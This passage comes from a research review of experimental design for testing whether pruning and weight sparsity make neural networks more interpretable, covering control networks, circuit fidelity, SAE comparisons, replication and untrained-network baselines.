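Some evidence avoids the criticism. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict the full model's errors on new inputs, a kind of test that Drori's second-name circuits failed. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* removes one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, so its method cannot create a mechanism by deleting thousands of parts.

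Optimising over masks can also find the right circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports perfect recovery of the known circuits in two transformers compiled from written programs. However, compiled models probably contain little besides the program, so a search has fewer wrong circuits to find. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found very similar circuits for indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B from five random starts. Drori's runs varied more, but the five similar circuits could all be wrong in the same way.

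Drori's nonsense task suggests a way to measure how much a search can find by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a related test for sets of attention heads. The test repeats the whole selection process under the assumption that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. If a set of heads beats this baseline, selection alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the paper cautions that the set may not be the only one that does so, or the smallest.

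Korznikov and colleagues measured the completeness of circuits in their children's-story model, which has sparse activations. They extracted a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts. On average, a circuit alone gave the target word about the same probability as the full model. Disabling the circuit cut that probability to a median of 12% of its original value, whereas disabling 11 random neurons in one example left it almost unchanged. In 5 cases, more than a fifth of the probability remained, which the researchers attribute, for some prompts, to other pathways supporting the same word. Each circuit explains a single prompt, so these scores do not show whether it would generalise.

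Stricter checks show no sign of improvement in the circuits of models pruned after training. Zhang tested circuits in the pruned vision transformers on held-out data. At 90% sparsity, they were larger than the dense model's circuits and slightly less faithful, with scores lower by 0.033 and 0.042. Circuit size depends heavily on how strongly the search penalises extra nodes. Quadrupling the penalty shrank the dense model's circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%, but the pruned models' circuits were larger than the dense model's at every strength Zhang tried.

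## How to tell an easier analysis from a changed representation

Suppose that 400 of a layer's 2,048 units (19.5%) match a human concept. If pruning removes 1,000 of the other units and the remaining units' responses don't change, the share rises to 38.2% (400 of 1,048). The only gain is in efficiency, which is useful because anyone looking for interpretable units now has about half as many to check.

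It is better to score the same units before and after pruning, because deletion can change both the number and the share of matching units even when the surviving units stay the same. If 100 of the 1,000 deleted units had matched a concept, the number would fall from 400 to 300 while the share rose from 19.5% to 28.6%. Suppose instead that none of the deleted units matched a concept, and that after retraining 450 of the 1,048 survivors do, or 42.9%. The share has risen by 23.4 points, of which 18.6 come from the choice of units to delete and 4.8 from changes in the surviving units.

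Unstructured pruning, which Frankle and Bau used, avoids this selection problem because it keeps all the units. But even when the units themselves change, pruning may not be the cause.

### What can pass for an interpretability effect

A loss of accuracy can make units look easier to describe. Von Rad and Seuffert's automated score, for example, was high even for some networks that classified no better than chance.

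Retraining changes a network even without pruning. Zhang compared the effects of extra training and pruning on measures of units, SAE features and saliency maps. In 10 of 14 comparisons, extra training alone had at least as large an effect as pruning 70% of the weights. Extra training also raised the vision transformer's average prediction confidence from 0.78 to 0.89, which improves some saliency map scores even if the maps are no better.

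Some measures improve simply because a model is sparse. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse weights "naturally" imply sparse circuits if each neuron and residual channel counts as a feature. A fall in the number of connections per circuit may therefore show only that the model is sparse. Zhang's circuits had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity as in the dense network, and about a ninth as many at 90%. But they made up 24.2% and 24.9% of the surviving weights, compared with 22.8% in the dense network, so they had grown slightly relative to the size of the network.

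Researchers often give a sparse network more units than the dense one they compare it with, and extra units can help separate features. Sparse weights can also make activations sparser, and Gao and colleagues consider activation sparsity closely related to feature quality. Either change could produce a gain in interpretability that researchers credit to the zeros in the weights.

Pruned networks are also easier to disrupt, which affects any test that deletes something. For example, pixel-removal tests of saliency maps treat a faster fall in confidence as a sign of a better map. In Zhang's experiment, confidence fell faster after pruning, but it also fell faster when Zhang removed pixels in random order. The maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense network to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%, so the faster fall came from the networks' fragility. Disrupting internal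 nodes also did more damage after pruning. When a random tenth of the nodes were fixed at their averages, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the networks at 70% sparsity kept about half, and those at 90% kept almost none.

### Seven networks to compare

No single control covers all of these possibilities. An experiment that did so would score seven networks:

- the dense network
- the dense network after the same extra training that the pruned network receives
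- the pruned and retrained network
- a network with the same share of zeros in random positions, retrained in the same way
- a smaller dense network with as many weights as the pruned one has left
- a dense network that stopped training when it reached the pruned network's loss
- a network of the same width and sparsity from weight-sparse training

Comparing the pruned network with the retrained dense one isolates the effect of removing weights. The dense network's extra training has to match the pruning procedure. If the pruned network had ordinary fine-tuning, the dense one needs the same data, learning rate and number of steps. If it was rewound, as in Frankle and Bau's work, the dense one has to be reset to the same early point and retrained as many times. Zhang's circuits took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original dense network. Extra training added 0.24 percentage points, and pruning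 added another 0.58. Comparing the pruned network only with the original would therefore have overstated the effect of pruning by about 40%.

The random mask shows whether it matters which weights are missing. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a careful version of this control for a set of 1,000 targeted weights. It sorts the weights of each matrix into ten groups by magnitude, then deletes as many random weights from each group as the targeted method did. This keeps the random deletions from falling in different layers or on larger weights than the targeted ones.

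Matching magnitudes stops working when pruning removes most of a network's weights. If a group has 100 weights and pruning deletes 80, only 20 others remain to choose from. Magnitude pruning makes this worse because it removes all the small weights. At high sparsity, a researcher can match the number of deletions in each matrix, or for each unit if the rule is Wanda, and treat the difference in magnitude as part of the pruning rule's effect.

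Random masks can also fail completely. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further while gradually removing connections, until a behaviour depends on very few of them. With 16 or fewer connections left, the gradual method kept an accuracy of 0.965, while a random mask of the same size, also retrained, reached 0.001. Comparing units in those two networks would mostly show the difference between a working network and a broken one. A random mask is therefore most informative at moderate sparsity, where both networks still work. The randomly masked network also needs the same retraining as the pruned one, which the random pruning in Khalid and colleagues' study lacked.

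Comparing the pruned network with a smaller dense one separates the effect of having few weights from that of having few connections per unit. At 90% sparsity, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs keeps 100,000 of its million weights. A dense layer with 100,000 weights would have about 316 inputs and 316 outputs. If the pruned network is clearer than the dense one, few weights alone cannot explain the difference, and the larger number of units probably matters.

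Comparing the pruned network with a dense network that has the same loss controls for ability. Using a checkpoint from the middle of the dense network's training would take the least compute, but the learning rate would still have been high at that point, and the weights would not have settled. A dense network from a shorter run that completes its own learning-rate schedule is a fairer comparison. Two networks with equal loss can still be good at different things, so they should also match in accuracy on the tasks or classes under study.

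Weight-sparse training tests whether the sparsity constraint has to be present while features form. Zhang suspects that it does, and proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* keeps such a comparison fair by training dense and weight-sparse models on the same five billion tokens with the same settings. It uses five sparsity levels and three seeds.

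Some controls take much more compute than others. The pruned network, the randomly masked one and the equally retrained dense one can all start from the same trained network, so each needs only retraining. The smaller, stopped and weight-sparse networks each need a separate training run. A researcher with enough compute for only two controls should choose the retrained dense network and the random mask, because together they separate the effects of retraining, of removing any weights and of removing particular ones.

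### What the hypotheses predict

The table gives the interpretability of the pruned network relative to each of the others, on a measure that does not reward sparsity itself:

| Compared with | No effect | Improvement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network with equal extra training, before accuracy falls | equal | clearer | less clear |
| Dense network with the same loss, after accuracy falls | equal | clearer | less clear |
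| Random mask, where both networks still work | equal | clearer | equal |
| Smaller dense network with as many weights | no prediction | equal or clearer | equal or clearer |
| Weight-sparse training | no prediction | equal or less clear | equal |

Only the comparisons with full-size dense networks separate the three hypotheses. The other comparisons help explain the result. If the pruned network were clearer than the retrained dense one but no clearer than the randomly masked one, removing almost any weights would have made the network clearer. That would count against the idea that pruning uncovers a simpler function by removing exactly the weights that obscured it.

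The entries under "no effect" need a margin, because two networks rarely score exactly the same and an experiment can be too small to detect a real difference. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as a tenth of the units, and claim "no effect" only if the uncertainty around the result rules out a larger one.

### Choosing and scoring the parts

Researchers should draw the same number of parts at random from each network. If they pick the clearest examples instead, a network with more units has an advantage because there are more to choose from. Units that are never active should be counted separately, since pruning can create them and there is nothing in them to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sample only nonzero weights. They also compare weights whose removal has a similar effect on the loss, because scores for weights with almost no effect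 are mostly numerical noise.

Raters should not know which network a unit comes from. A unit's incoming weights would reveal this, because a unit in a pruned network has far fewer of them. It is safer to leave out the connections, show the same number of example inputs for every unit, and mix the units from all seven networks. The same precautions apply to an automated rater, and the same language model has to judge every network.

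A description of a unit counts as correct only if it predicts the unit's activation on new inputs. One rater writes the description from some of the inputs, and a second rater uses it to predict the unit's activation on others. The new inputs should include some that activate the unit only moderately, because a second feature that activates the unit weakly seldom appears in the inputs that activate it most. Giving the second rater a different unit's description shows how accurate the predictions would be by guessing.

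Circuits need equal fidelity as well as equal data. A circuit that reproduces its model less closely can be smaller for that reason alone, so Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until all of them reproduced their own model's decisions equally well. Raw agreement is a poor measure for this. Suppose the model assigns 10 of 100 images to a class and its circuit assigns none. They agree on 90 images, although the circuit never recognises the class. Zhang used Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

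κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0.

Minor search settings also affect the measured circuit size. When Zhang showed the search all images of the class first, the circuits of a network pruned to 90% sparsity were 6.1 points larger than the dense network's. The difference was 1.46 points when the images were shuffled. The search can also let a few remaining nodes amplify their signal through normalisation, as in Drori's experiments. Zhang limited this by keeping the normalisation's divisor at least as large as in the full model. Without the limit, the dense network's circuits lost much more fidelity than those of the networks at 90% sparsity, which made the pruned networks' circuits look smaller.

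### Several measures and two kinds of SAE

The senses of "disentangled" can diverge, so one score cannot measure them all. A reasonable set would include concept matching or human descriptions for units, circuit size in nodes, a dictionary measure, and, when the data have known factors, DCI. Modularity needs a comparison with shuffled weights, and the result depends on how they are shuffled. Zhang measured modularity by how much easier a network was to cut than its shuffled copies. Pruning to 70% with Wanda raised this score from 0.27 to 0.54. When Zhang left the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the pruned network scored 0.33, so most of the added structure was in the positions of the zeros.

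More measures also mean more chances of a false positive. If pruning had no effect, five independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result 23% of the time. Repeating the five tests at six sparsity levels would make 30 tests and raise that chance to 79%. Researchers should therefore name the main measure and the main sparsity level before looking at the results. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* did this for its circuit graphs, which came from models at 75% sparsity.

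The experiment needs one SAE that is trained on the dense network and applied unchanged to the others, and a new SAE trained for each network. The new SAEs should have the same dictionary size, number of active features and training data, because otherwise one may be a better SAE than the others.

SAEs need different starting directions when their dictionaries are compared, for the reason given earlier. The comparison also needs a baseline, which the equally retrained dense network can provide. If that network's SAE shares as many features with the original network's SAE as the pruned network's SAE does, pruning has caused no feature turnover beyond that caused by retraining.

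### Training runs as the unit of replication

A layer with 2,048 units gives 2,048 scores, but they all come from one training run, and another run might shift them all in the same direction. The sample size for a claim about pruning is therefore the number of separately trained networks. Zhang's intervals come from resampling 100 image classes, so they show how the result might change with other classes but, as Zhang acknowledges, not with another training run.

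Suppose that dense networks average 400 interpretable units, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs, and that pruned networks vary as much. With three runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±91 units, so a gain of 80 units, or a fifth, could go unnoticed. With ten runs of each, the interval narrows to about ±38 units.

Pairing can reduce this uncertainty with little extra computation. The researcher can make a pruned, a randomly masked and an equally retrained copy of each dense network, take the differences within each group of four, and average them over the groups. This mostly cancels differences between the original networks. The smaller, stopped and weight-sparse networks have no matching dense network, so they need more runs for the same precision.

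### Testing the measure on untrained networks

Even with all these controls, the measure may reflect something other than what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. One version used the weights from before training. In others, they replaced each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors.

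Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE. A language model described what activated each feature, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated it. Scores for trained and random models were often surprisingly similar. Random models scored relatively poorly at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise for every token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

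The noise control suggests that random models do well because they still process a word such as "cat" in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds to "cat", and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, features mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens.

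A narrower response is not always an improvement. Under Zhang's label entropy, a unit that responds to fewer image classes counts as more interpretable, but Heap and colleagues found that narrow responses to tokens are typical of models that have learned nothing. If pruning made a language model's features respond to single words, they would be easier to describe and the interpretability score would rise, even though the model had lost its more abstract features.

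For pruning, the check should cover untrained networks both with and without zeros. Suppose a measure gives these averages:

| | Dense | 90% sparsity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Untrained | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The trained networks score higher than the untrained ones, so the measure detects something learned. But pruning raises both scores by the same amount, which suggests the gain comes from sparsity alone. This can happen with real measures, since Khan and colleagues found more concept matches after setting weights to zero in a network whose other weights were still random. The untrained networks should have the same number of zeros in each matrix as the trained ones, and their remaining weights should be similar in size.

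A measure should also respond when there is something to find. Zhang tested this for circuits by pruning 70% of the weights without retraining, then restoring only the deleted weights that belonged to the dense network's circuit for one class. Pruning reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring their circuit brought it back to 92%. Over 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from pruning with Wanda, while restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. The circuits therefore contained weights that their classes depended on, so the search did not fail to find smaller circuits after pruning because it was picking arbitrary nodes.

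Randomly rotating a dense network's activations, as Bau and colleagues did, provides a similar check for measures of single units. If a measure's score does not fall after the rotation, the measure would probably also miss a realignment caused by pruning.

### Reporting analysis time separately

If describing a unit takes ten minutes, describing all 2,048 units in the opening example takes 341 hours, and describing the 1,048 left after pruning takes 175. The time saved may justify pruning even if every unit is exactly as hard to understand as before. Researchers should report this saving as an efficiency effect.

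The time per unit is harder to interpret. It might drop from ten minutes to six because the unit has fewer connections to trace, or because it now responds to one feature instead of two. To separate these causes, the researcher can run the test twice. In the first run, raters see only a unit's activations and have a fixed time limit, so more accurate predictions on new inputs suggest that what the unit represents has changed. In the second, raters can also inspect the connections and take as long as they need to reach a set accuracy, so the drop in their time measures the total time saved. Gao and colleagues' figure of about a day per circuit could be used to estimate time saved only if people of similar skill also explained the same tasks in a dense model with equal loss.

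### Controls in the main studies

None of the studies in the table below combines an equally retrained dense network with a random pruning mask. Zhang's is the strongest on retraining, and Bebchuk and Shavit's on random connections and repeated runs, though their networks compute logical formulas rather than learning from images or text. A dash means that the main comparison lacks the control:

| Study | Dense network with equal extra training | Equal accuracy or loss | Random comparison | Networks |
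|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Bau | – | yes, until 16.8% of weights were left | – | three initialisations |
| Bebchuk and Shavit | – | nearly, for the rewound ticket | random connections, retrained | five seeds |
| Zhang | yes | within 1.3 points at 70% sparsity | shuffled weights, random circuits, random pixel order | intervals cover classes, not training runs |
| Borobia and colleagues | not needed, as they did not retrain | – | SAEs from different seeds | three models, at least three SAE seeds per condition |
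| Gao and colleagues | not needed, as sparsity began in training | yes, pretraining loss | – | one sparse and one dense model |
| Drori | not needed, as sparsity began in training | yes, task loss | a nonsense task | three sparse models and one dense |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | not needed, as sparsity began in training | –, but they compare weights of similar impact | expected score of a random description | two sparse models and two dense |
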